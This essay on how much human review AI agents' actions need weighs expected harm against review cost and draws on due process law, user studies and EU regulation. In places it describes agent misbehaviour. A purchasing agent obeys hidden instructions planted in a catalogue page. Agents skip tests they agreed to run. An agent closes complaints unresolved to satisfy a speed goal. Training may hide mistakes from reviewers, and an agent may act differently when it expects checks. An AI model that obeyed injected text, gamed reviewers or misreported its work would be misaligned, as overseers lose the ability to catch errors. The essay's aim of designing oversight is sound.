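| $0.40 | 20% | 100% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| $0.60 | 30% | 78% | $1.46 | $1.50 |
| $0.67 | One third | 67% | $1.56 | $1.67 |
| $0.80 | 40% | 50% | $1.70 | $2.00 |
| $1.60 | 80% | 8% | $1.98 | $4.00 |

The book says the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78% when harm is "a third of review cost", but that figure is for a ratio of 0.3. At exactly a third, the company should review one action in three, not the book's "about a fifth". The book's other example, 8% at a ratio of 0.8, is correct. The book also says that full autonomy isn't worthwhile when harm is below the cost of review, but by its own formula, full autonomy is best whenever h is at or below c/(1 + 2β), which is 50 cents here.

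The model shows that the simple rule can lead to too little review. At an expected harm of 80 cents per action, no action would be reviewed under the rule, because a review costs $2. But when nothing is reviewed, checking one action averts $3.20 in expected harm, because it also stops an error from spreading. Reviewing half of the actions saves 30 cents per action compared with reviewing all or none, the largest saving a mixture can achieve in the example. At most other levels of harm, reviewing all or none, whichever is cheaper, costs nearly as little as the best mixture.

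The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share d, and the errors they miss spread like any others, checking one more action prevents d times as much harm. With a catch rate of 60%, the $3.20 falls to $1.92, and the company should go back to reviewing nothing. At an expected harm of $1.60, it should review everything, because even the last few reviews prevent slightly more than $2 of harm each.

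Nobody has estimated β for a working agent, as the book acknowledges. A company could estimate it by varying the share of actions it reviews. Suppose the average harm per unreviewed action is $1.10 when a quarter of actions go unreviewed and $1.70 when three quarters do. The model gives an h of 80 cents and a β of 1.5. Even with good estimates, the model covers only how many actions to review, not which ones. It treats all actions as equally likely to spread errors, but a query that sets 40 refunds matters far more than one that nobody uses again.

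### Reviewing plans and whole tasks

If harm comes from a combination of steps, a company could review the whole task. Suppose a task has 50 actions, each with an expected loss of 50 cents. An action deserves review only if its expected loss reaches $2.18, so a company that judged each action separately would check nothing and expect to lose $25. Reviewing the whole task for about five minutes would reduce the total cost to $7.50, if errors were as quick to find as in a single refund. But a reviewer has to read much more to understand 50 actions. If finding errors took ten times as long, the best review would save only about 20 cents.

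Reviewing the plan is quicker and can catch an early mistake before the agent acts on it. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), ten software practitioners described how they reviewed plans. Six skimmed them, limited their reading time or simply approved them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes.

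Felder and colleagues then built a tool that lets developers comment on specific parts of a plan and shows them the agent's assumptions. Sixteen developers each planned one feature with this tool and another with the standard plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Review and revision took an average of 18 minutes with the new tool, including time waiting for the agent, and 8 minutes without it. Developers asked for more corrections to what the software should do, and for more tests, when using the new tool.

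The agents did not always keep to the plans. Felder and colleagues traced 51 of the developers' requests from the accepted plans into the finished code. The agents followed 31 of 33 requests with the new tool and 11 of 18 with the standard one. Most of the failures with the standard tool involved tests or other checks that the agent had agreed to do and then skipped. Every implementation passed the researchers' own tests, including one in which the agent wrote only the server code and left out the planned web and mobile changes. A company that approves plans therefore also needs to compare the finished work with them.

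A person who approves a high-level plan also cannot catch a wrong value in a later command, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out. For example, a plan to "refund customers affected by the outage" could be correct, but the agent could still enter $400 instead of $40. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably find agents' errors by checking only the result.

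A record of the agent's steps may not help a reviewer much if it mainly shows that the agent acted sensibly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge answers that an agent had found on the web. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. In a later test of a display built around requirements and assumptions, people found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

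A company could reasonably review the plan for wrong assumptions, require approval for the few actions that could do great harm on their own, and check the result against the original request. The earlier formulas still apply, but the company has to measure the catch rate of each kind of check separately. It shouldn't add these rates together, because a plan reviewer and a result reviewer may catch the same mistakes.

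### Errors that copies share

Different hearing officers decided Chicago's parking cases, so one officer's misunderstanding would affect only that officer's cases. But a company may run hundreds of copies of one agent with the same model and instructions, so a misunderstanding can affect all of them at once.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an invented example of a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's catalogue page containing hidden instructions to treat a rival's prices as unavailable. The agent follows them and pays 20% above the market price 40 times before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page once would probably have placed one bad order.

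When errors share a cause, the average loss stays the same, but the best way to check for them changes greatly. Suppose a shop issues 950 refunds a day, 3% of them are wrong, and each wrong one costs $400. If the errors are independent, about 28 refunds are wrong each day. If they all come from faults that make every refund wrong on 3% of days, the shop has about 11 such days a year, each costing $380,000. The average loss is $11,400 a day in both cases.

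With independent errors, checking five refunds for two minutes each averts an average loss of $36. With shared errors, a reviewer who checks the first five refunds of a bad day has a 99% chance of finding a mistake and can stop the rest. Those ten minutes of review then avert an average loss of more than $11,000 a day. This assumes that the fault is present from the morning, so the shop should spread a few checks over the day in case it appears later. It also assumes that the reviewer has a separate 60% chance of noticing the mistake in each refund. If the reviewer can't recognize 40% of faults at all, checking either five or 50 refunds finds only 60% of the faults.

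Shared errors also make a clean record less reassuring. If an audit of 400 independent refunds found no errors, the company could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.75%. If the refunds came in ten batches of 40, and each batch was either entirely right or entirely wrong, the audit would amount to ten independent checks, and the upper bound on the error rate would be 26%. The company would learn much more from auditing a few refunds in each of 100 batches.

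### When review changes the agent

The review rule treats p as fixed, but review can change it. The same complication arises in law. *Information and the Aim of Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2015) distinguishes decisions about proposed conduct, such as a merger or a new drug, from decisions about past conduct, such as an accident or a crime.

When an authority decides whether to allow proposed conduct, better information is valuable because it leads to better decisions. Its net value is the harm from bad proposals the authority would otherwise have allowed, plus the benefit of good ones it would otherwise have stopped, minus the losses from any new mistakes and the resources spent getting the information. The same reasoning applies to approving an agent's action, and the rule with false blocks is a version of this calculation.

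When courts judge past conduct, the harm has already happened, and Kaplow argues that accuracy in deciding who is liable is valuable because it affects how people behave beforehand. If courts distinguish harmful acts from harmless ones more reliably, people commit fewer harmful acts and are less afraid to do harmless ones. Accuracy that nobody could have anticipated has no such effect. A driver can't know how much a future accident victim would have earned, so working out that figure more precisely won't make anyone drive more carefully, although it may compensate the victim better. *Accuracy in Adjudication*, an earlier survey by Kaplow (1998), also concluded that the benefits of accuracy vary greatly by context.

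An audit resembles a judgment of past conduct. If the agent doesn't learn from the result, the audit gives it no reason to act differently, and an audit that comes too late to recover any money then prevents no losses. But the company may use the findings to correct the agent's instructions or to train it. Suppose an $800 audit of 400 refunds reveals a misunderstanding, and correcting it reduces the error rate from 3% to 2.5%. At 950 refunds a day, the shop then saves $1,900 a day. The simple rule leaves out this benefit, so it undervalues audits that explain why errors happen.

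Training an agent on reviewers' verdicts can also go wrong, because it rewards the agent for winning reviewers' approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a similar example for written goals, in which an agent told to resolve complaints quickly closes them unresolved. The table shows two ways training could cut the share of refunds that reviewers correctly reject, from 1.8% to 0.6%.

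| | Before training | Agent makes fewer obvious mistakes | Agent's mistakes become harder to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds that reviewers reject | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Wrong refunds that reviewers miss | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Chance of error (p) | 3% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Catch rate (d) | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| Loss that gets through, per refund | $4.80 | $4.80 | $9.60 |

The company would see the same fall in rejections in both cases. In one, the agent has improved and the shop could review less. In the other, the loss that gets past review has doubled. To tell them apart, the company needs a second audit that uses evidence the first reviewers didn't have, such as whether the lamp really arrived broken. It should keep some of the audit's verdicts out of training so they remain an independent test.

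An agent may also behave differently when it has signs that someone will check its work. For example, it might leave doubtful cases to the reviewer instead of investigating them. The error rate among reviewed actions would then be a poor estimate of the rate among unreviewed ones. The company can avoid this by choosing at random which actions to audit, after the agent has taken them and without signaling the audit beforehand. Hiding the check is harder with approvals, since the agent can often tell that a tool requires one.

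### People who can't object

Before the government stopped Eldridge's benefits, it told him why and invited him to reply. Due process relies partly on the affected person for accuracy, because that person often knows facts the official doesn't and has a strong reason to look for more evidence when a lot is at stake. An agent's reviewer usually works for the company that runs the agent and sees only the company's records. A customer whose refund the agent refuses may never learn why.

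The company could give advance notice, as in the letter to Eldridge. Before refusing a large refund, the agent could send the customer its reasons and wait a day for an answer. A message costs almost nothing and shows respect, and the answer may reveal a mistake that no reviewer could have found in the file. Notice works less well when it would help a fraudster or when the company can't identify the people at risk.

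Reviewers who work for the company also share its incentives. In his 1973 article, Posner worried about government agencies that both bring cases and decide them. Such an agency gains from a successful prosecution but doesn't bear the cost of punishing someone innocent, so it may punish too many innocent people. He considered this a strong argument for letting courts review the agency's findings of fact. A shop that refuses valid refunds is in a similar position. Each false block costs the shop $30, but if one in ten of the affected customers gives up on a $400 refund, the shop keeps an average of $40 per block. In that case it gains an average of $10 from each of its reviewers' mistakes and has little reason to correct them.

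The same gap leads companies to buy too little review when an agent's mistakes harm outsiders, just as Posner's company bought too little safety equipment. Suppose an agent's message has an expected harm of $10, and the company would bear 20% of it. The company's expected loss is $2, just under the $2.18 at which review becomes worthwhile, so it doesn't check the message. If everyone's losses are counted, 3.3 minutes of review would be justified, reducing the total cost, including review, from $10 to about $5.50.

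Outsiders can sometimes protect themselves. Posner noted that people who don't expect courts to compensate them have a reason to take their own precautions. The Philadelphia police, for example, had a spam filter that stopped Anthropic's false tip. But relying on outsiders' precautions wastes money if the company could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

The usual remedy is to make the company pay for the harm it causes, so that its H matches everyone's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains why this is difficult with agents. In its purchasing example, the rival supplier lost sales because of the hidden instructions, the software that retrieved the page containing them, the model that followed them, the company that let the agent place orders, and the long gap between reviews. A court can't divide the blame without a record of what the agent read and did. Companies could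 keep such a record for each action, but a company that expects to be sued has a reason to keep fewer records, so a law that makes companies liable may also have to require them.

### Deciding what counts as an error

A police officer can usually see whether a car is illegally parked, because the city has written down where parking is allowed. People who give instructions to agents often haven't decided what they want in that much detail. In another of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed wanted different calculations, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. Several people changed their goals after seeing what the agent had found. Another person noticed that a list was missing one of six recipes and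 considered it good enough.

Trained judges disagree too. Hu and colleagues had three people independently sort 100 runs into six outcomes, such as safe completion or accidental harm. Their agreement was 0.70, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Pairs of judges agreed more, from 0.78 to 0.96, on the simpler question of whether a run was harmful.

Researchers who look for agents' mistakes have had to define what counts as one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) defines an error as something that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at that point and that contributed to a bad outcome. *ROSS* (2026), a method for training models on their own work, doesn't count a reasonable search that finds nothing as an error, but does count a confirmed mistake even if the agent later succeeds. The definition affects where the mistake appears to be. Wang and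 colleagues looked for the earliest departure that led to the failure, and in 37 of 88 runs they placed it before the step that earlier human judges had called decisive.

These definitions work for judging or training an agent, but they can give the wrong p for a review policy. Suppose a customer sends a convincing forged photo of a broken lamp and the agent pays the refund. The agent acted reasonably on its evidence, but the shop lost $400. If a reviewer could have discovered the forgery, the refund should count as wrong when the shop decides whether to review. For a review policy, an action is wrong if the company would have wanted to stop it had it known the relevant facts at the time. A customer's later change of mind doesn't make the earlier action wrong.

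The company should write this standard down with examples and have two auditors apply it separately. If they agree that eight refunds out of 400 are wrong and disagree about eight more, the observed error rate is between 2% and 4%. Both figures are above the 1.45% at which a two-minute review becomes worthwhile, so the disagreement doesn't change the decision. If the threshold were 3%, the company would have to settle the disputed cases before deciding, and it might find that its refund policy was unclear.

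An agent can also resolve an ambiguity by asking the user. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a procedure in which the agent reads a plan it intends to carry out and then looks for ambiguities. If an important choice remains open, it asks the user before doing any work that depends on the answer. Suppose an agent would guess the user's meaning correctly 80% of the time, and a wrong guess costs $20 in wasted work. Asking takes a minute of the user's time, worth $1, and saves an average of $4. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study wanted more questions of this kind, and two asked for them to be grouped into a single interruption.

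## Objections to putting numbers on review

### The numbers are invented

Most of the figures in the calculations so far were estimated or made up. In *Van Harken*, Posner assumed the error rates, and in *Sutton* he conceded that judges will rarely be able to put numbers into the test. If a company has to guess p, d or H, multiplying them doesn't make the guesses more reliable, but the result may look like a measurement.

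Cass (1986), in a review of Jerry Mashaw's book *Due Process in the Administrative State*, noted that a court would need an enormous amount of information to apply *Mathews* in earnest. It would have to know what each procedure achieves and how much people value the results. Legislatures may find that information easier to get than courts do. A company that runs an agent is better placed than a court because it can audit its logs and test its reviewers, but it will still have to guess some figures, especially the harm from rare disasters.

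Rough figures are good enough if quite different ones would lead to the same decision. A company can test this by making each figure ten times less favourable to its decision and seeing whether the decision changes. The table shows this test for the three example actions and a two-minute review that costs $2.

| Action | Decision | Loss averted by review | One figure wrong tenfold | Two figures wrong tenfold | All three wrong |
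|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | Skip | $0.03 | $0.30 | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| Refund | Review | $7.20 | $0.72 | $0.07 | Under $0.01 |
| Database deletion | Review | $240 | $24 | $2.40 | $0.24 |

For the query, p and H rise tenfold, but the catch rate can only rise from 60% to 100%, as it does in the last column.

The company can skip reviewing the query even if it has badly underestimated either the chance of error or the harm, though not both. It should review the deletion even if any two of its figures are ten times too high. For the refund, however, a fourfold mistake in any one figure would reverse the decision. The company should therefore focus its auditing on refunds and not worry much about the exact figures for the other two.

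A tenfold range isn't always wide enough. In the earlier example of the leaked customer list, the average harm was 11 times the estimate from a typical sample. Estimates can also be wrong in the same direction, as when a company that is too optimistic about its agent underestimates both how often it errs and how much damage it does.

Wrong figures also affect how long a review should take, but less than one might expect. The best review of the deletion takes 11.4 minutes if the expected loss is $400. If the true expected loss is only $40, the company wastes about $3 by reviewing for that long. If the true expected loss is $4,000, stopping after 11.4 minutes costs about $15 more than the best review would. A company that is unsure does better to review a little too long than to stop too soon.

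### Asking what the numbers would have to be

Break-even analysis lets a company avoid some of the guessing. Instead of estimating a figure, the company asks how large the figure would have to be for review to pay. Rearranging the review rule gives

p = c / (d × H)

H = c / (p × d)

d = c / (p × H)

With each action's other figures unchanged, a two-minute review breaks even at these values.

| Action | Chance of error (p) | Harm (H) | Catch rate (d) |
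|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | 67% | $333 | Impossible |
| Refund | 0.83% | $111 | 17% |
| Database deletion | 1 in 60,000 | $1,667 | 0.5% |

An engineer may not know whether losing a database would cost $50,000 or $500,000, but can probably say that it would cost more than $1,667. It is more useful for the engineer to consider whether a wrong query could do $333 of harm on average. It might if some queries open confidential files, and the company should put those queries in a separate class.

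Each break-even value depends on the other figures being right. If one deletion in 5,000 is wrong, instead of one in 500, the harm has to reach $16,667 before the review pays for itself. When both p and H are uncertain, it is safer to ask whether their product exceeds $3.33, the expected loss at which a two-minute review breaks even.

The earlier check on *Van Harken*, whose result didn't depend on Posner's invented error rates, was also a break-even analysis.

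When a judge has to assume a number, later data may measure something different. IRRPP's *475,106 Mistakes*, from a research institute at the University of Illinois Chicago, examined parking tickets that Chicago officials had issued by mistake. Drivers contested only 7% of them. This figure can't confirm or refute Posner's 5%, which was the share of hearings that wrongly go against the driver, but it reveals a harm that his calculation left out. The other 93%, or about 442,000 tickets, never reached a hearing officer, so a more accurate hearing would not have corrected them.

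### What people can measure crowds out what they can't

Another objection applies even when some of the numbers are good. The Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that people give calculated figures too much weight and neglect whatever they can't calculate.

One of his examples was a robbery trial in California. An elderly woman saw a young blonde woman running away after the robbery, and a neighbour saw a woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested a couple who seemed to match. At their trial, the prosecutor asked a mathematics instructor to assume a probability for each of six features, such as one in ten for a partly yellow car and one in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Multiplying all six gave one in 12 million, which the prosecutor presented as the chance that the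 couple were innocent. The jury convicted them.

The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968. Nobody had produced evidence for the six probabilities. Multiplying them was also wrong, because features such as beards and moustaches tend to go together. Even if the figure of one in 12 million had been correct, it would have been the chance that a random couple matched the description, not the chance that a matching couple was innocent. Among 24 million couples, we would expect two to match, so a matching couple picked at random would have about an even chance of being innocent.

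The court's remaining objection is the most important for AI agents. The witnesses might have been mistaken or lying, or the robbers might have worn disguises. A jury normally considers such possibilities, but these jurors might have ignored them because the calculation included no figures for them.

A company can make the same mistake. Suppose it calculates that a deletion has a one in a million chance of being wrong, assuming that its list of unused databases is correct. The expected loss is 20 cents, so it skips the review. But suppose the list is wrong for one database in 1,000, and half of the deletions based on a wrong entry destroy something the company needs. The true chance of error is then about one in 2,000, and the expected loss is $100. The company should also estimate the chance that its assumptions are false, which may be much larger than the chance of error it calculated.

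LLRX's *Calculating Justice* (2013) quotes a reply to Tribe from the *New York Times*, which said courts should make sure mathematics is sound rather than throw it out. Checking the mathematics would have prevented most of the mistakes in the robbery trial. But Tribe argued that when a method carries a high risk of misuse, the harm from that misuse counts against the method. In the 1899 trial of the French officer Alfred Dreyfus, prosecution witnesses used nonsensical probabilities to link him to a document. His lawyer and the government's representative both said they had not understood a word of the demonstration.

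A company has more time than a jury and can correct its figures later. But a manager who sees only "expected loss: $0.20" on a screen is in much the same position as the jurors. Showing the assumptions and the omitted harms next to the figure would help.

The majority in *Mathews* considered the typical resources of disabled workers' families but left out some of the harm. Justice William Brennan, in a dissent joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, wrote that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, the lender foreclosed on his family's home and creditors repossessed their furniture, so that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Brennan called the majority's view that a recipient might suffer only a limited loss "speculative". He argued that Congress had presumed need by providing the benefits without requiring recipients to prove it, and that it was not the Court's role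 to belittle that need.

The average harm should include foreclosures, even though the majority could reply that one family's experience shouldn't set the rule for millions. The majority noted that about 480,000 of the roughly two million disabled workers on these benefits also received a separate benefit for the poor, and could have a hearing before that second benefit stopped, so many of the neediest people already had some protection. But if one in 20 wrongly cut-off families lost its home, and each loss did $40,000 of harm, the average harm would rise by $2,000.

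### The value of being heard

Some of what the calculation leaves out is unrelated to accuracy. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, published in 1976, the year of the decision, Mashaw argued that the Court had focused on technique when it should have asked what due process is for. A person may want to be heard even if it won't change the outcome. Lawson, Ferguson and Montero (2005), in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood*, quote Mashaw's warning that shutting people out causes "alienation and a loss of that dignity and self-respect" that society values for their own sake.

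Adding this value to the review rule can change the answer. Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to decide when to stop payments, and 5% of its decisions are wrong. Each wrong decision does $600 of harm before an appeal corrects it. Having an official phone the recipient first would cost $25 and prevent half of the errors. The call would prevent only $15 of harm on average, so the agency should skip it if only accuracy matters. But the call also lets every recipient be heard, including the 95% whose benefits the agency is right to stop. If being heard is worth at least $10 to the average recipient, the agency should make the call.

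Nobody knows whether it is worth $10, and Mashaw didn't claim to. In the 1985 book, he admitted that he could "specify no algorithm for the unimpeachable resolution of due process claims". As Cass explains, Mashaw's theory requires weighing respect against other claims, with no obvious way to decide how much weight to give it. The theory therefore gives an agency a reason to consider the call but doesn't provide a way to decide whether to make it.

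It also matters whether the person affected by a decision gets heard. An official or second reviewer who silently checks the file may catch mistakes, but this gives the person no more say than before. A company that cares about this has to let the person respond to someone with the power to change the decision.

Most of what agents do doesn't involve judging anybody. If a coding agent edits a file in its own company's project, there is no one whose dignity requires a hearing, and the company can decide on review by comparing costs. Denying someone a government benefit is the clearest case for a hearing, because the government has power over the person, the decision depends on facts about that person's life, and the loss may be serious. The US constitutional rule restricts governments and not private companies. Some private decisions are similar, such as freezing a bank account or rejecting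 a job application, though refusing a $40 refund is a weaker case.

Mashaw's book offers a way to sort such cases. According to Cass, it describes four kinds of process, each legitimate for its own reason. Negotiation needs real consent, voting needs a chance to take part, administration must be rational and efficient, and adjudication must be fair. Editing a file is administration, so efficiency is a good standard for it. Denying a benefit is adjudication, so it must be fair. An agent that bargains with a supplier is negotiating, and if it gets a good price by lying, the supplier hasn't truly consented. A reviewer who checked only whether the company had paid too much would miss that.

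### A checklist that became a formula

Lawson and colleagues think many of these critics expect too much of *Mathews*. In their view, the Court meant its factors to give lawyers and judges a common vocabulary for arguing about whether a procedure was fair, not to produce decisions.

The history supports this reading. The three factors came from the government's Supreme Court brief, written under Solicitor General Robert Bork. They exactly matched the three arguments the government had relied on in the trial court, about recipients' need, the medical evidence and the disruption that earlier hearings would cause. The trial judge had rejected all three. A union federation supporting Eldridge accepted the factors and disputed only how they applied to his case. The Court adopted them and said that due process "generally" requires considering them, which left room for others.

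Later courts treated the list as a test. In 1981, in a case about the right to a lawyer, the Supreme Court described how to balance the factors and "set their net weight in the scales". In 2004, in a case about an American citizen whom the government held as an enemy combatant, it wrote that *Mathews* "dictates" how to determine the process someone is due. Critics, including one whom Lawson and colleagues quote, objected that one can't weigh things that have no common unit.

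Lawson and colleagues agree that the factors don't work for reaching or predicting decisions. They argue that *Mathews* is still useful for starting a conversation about fairness, as long as nobody expects it to settle the question. Using it also doesn't commit anyone to the view that accuracy is the only purpose of procedure. The government stressed accuracy because it expected to win on that point.

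Posner supplied the multiplication in the review rule, which weakens any claim that the rule has the Supreme Court's authority. The rule also works only if someone can state the harm and the cost of review in the same unit. That is easy for refunds, but for a wrongly denied disability benefit it requires a moral judgment that arithmetic can't provide.

But a company can't discuss each of 10,000 actions a day, so its software needs rules for which ones to hold for review. The people responsible can have the discussion when they set the tiers, starting with p, d, H and c and adding whatever that list omits. Once they have decided that an agent may never stop a benefit without a person's approval, they can use the formula to divide the remaining reviewer time among the other actions.

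### Whoever chooses the numbers

The government's lawyers gained an advantage in *Mathews* by choosing the factors, and a company that chooses its own figures has a larger one. A manager who wants to stop reviewing refunds could reduce p, d and H by a third each, which cuts the benefit of a review from $7.20 to $2.13, and raise the cost by a third, from $2 to $2.67. The review then costs more than it saves, although none of the four changes looks unreasonable alone. This may happen without dishonesty, because a company that bears only part of the harm has little reason to question figures that save it money.

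Publishing the figures would let other people find such mistakes. For each figure, the company could give the source, the date of the last measurement, and how much the figure would have to change to alter the decision. It could also settle on its estimates before calculating the result, so that nobody adjusts them to get a preferred answer.

Courts can sometimes force disclosure. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* describes a lawsuit by patients who say that the insurer UnitedHealth Group used an AI program to deny them necessary care. In March 2026, a federal court ordered the defendants to disclose the program's error rates. The patients allege an error rate of 90%, because nine out of ten appealed denials were reversed. Like the highest reversal rate in *Mathews*, that figure covers only appealed cases, so the court would need a random sample of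 all denials to estimate the true rate.

An outside auditor could draw such a sample, but must be free to choose the cases. If the company hands over 400 refunds it has already checked, the auditor will learn little about the rest. The auditor should also test the reviewers, because a company can overstate how many errors they catch as easily as it can understate how many its agent makes. Publishing every detail would be risky, since a fraudster could use the exact thresholds to avoid review. The company can give the thresholds to the auditor and publish only the overall results.

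The evidence will often be too weak to show whether review is worthwhile, and then the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The earlier audit of 200 refunds, for example, was too small to settle the question. The company would have to keep reviewing if it had to prove that skipping review was safe, but it could stop if customers had to prove that review was necessary. In *Mathews*, the Court put the burden largely on Eldridge, since it gave weight to officials' own belief that their procedures were fair.

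A sensible rule would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the more expensive risk. Reviewing a deletion unnecessarily costs $2, while wrongly skipping the review costs $240 on average on the original figures, so the company should have to justify skipping it. For the database query, an unnecessary review costs more than a wrongly skipped one, so anyone who wants a person to check every lookup should have to justify that. It also makes sense for the company to bear the burden when only it has the records needed to answer the question.

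In an article for the Petrie-Flom Center, the law professor Diane Hoffmann objects that even a careful assessment can begin too late. US agencies have to assess the impact of important AI systems, but Hoffmann argues that they assume they will use the system and consider only how to reduce its risks. She proposes that an agency first decide whether AI should make the decision at all, by considering whose interests are at stake, what kind of judgment the decision requires, what the technology can do, what role people would have, and what the law demands. If the agency thought the benefits outweighed the risks, it would then ask the public for comments. This would involve more people in choosing the figures, although it would be excessive for a system that only sorts incoming mail.

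### A minimum of human review

Another answer to these objections is to guarantee some human involvement whatever the result of the calculation. For example, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorizes or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

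This is close to what Mashaw wanted, and it applies to roughly the right actions. It would normally cover an agent that refuses someone a loan on its own, but not one that edits a file. Adding a person who automatically accepts the computer's answer might not avoid the rule. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

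Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, so Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police, migration and border uses.

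These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding on public benefits or screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

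Even a strict minimum for human review guarantees only that people take part, and they may still miss errors. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of wrong matches, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%. An organization that must provide human review should still measure how well it works.

A guarantee can also harm the people it is meant to help. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) criticized a draft US government memo that required federal agencies to let people opt out of AI review "where practicable". Daniel Ho, a co-author, also co-wrote the article arguing that due process requires agencies to measure their errors. Martin and colleagues accept that extensive safeguards may suit a system like Michigan's, which accused people of fraud by itself. But agencies also use AI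 to turn scanned pages into text, find relevant documents and check whether someone has left a form blank. If an absolute right to opt out covered all these uses, an agency would have to run a second system without AI, and everyone might wait longer for a decision.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 benefit claims a week and has 700 hours of staff time. With software that checks forms for missing answers, each claim takes 40 minutes, or 667 hours a week for all of them. Without it, each claim takes 50 minutes. If 30% of people opt out of the software, the work rises to 717 hours and the backlog grows by about 23 claims a week, which also delays people who didn't opt out.

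Human decisions can also be slow or wrong. Martin and colleagues report that US states paid 97% of unemployment benefits on time before the pandemic, but less than 60% when applications surged. Nearly half of food assistance refusals in 2022 were wrong or lacked proper notice. Someone who opts out of an accurate system may get a slower decision that is more likely to be wrong.

The final memo of March 2024, which the Trump administration replaced in 2025, moderated some of the requirements. Martin and colleagues still objected to the memo's structure, because a system either counted as affecting rights, which triggered a standard set of safeguards, or it didn't. They would instead increase scrutiny as a system gains influence over the outcome. Agencies would regularly have people check a random sample of its outputs, and would test how well staff and software work together.

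Their argument is strong against a right to refuse every use of AI, but much weaker against a right to have a person reconsider a serious decision, which is closer to what Article 22 provides. If the same office refuses 200 of its 1,000 weekly claims and a quarter of those claimants ask for a 30-minute human review, the reviews add 25 hours a week and bring the total to 692. The staff can do that much without a growing backlog. Some of the reviews will fail the cost test because they correct too few mistakes, but they will still give claimants a chance to respond.
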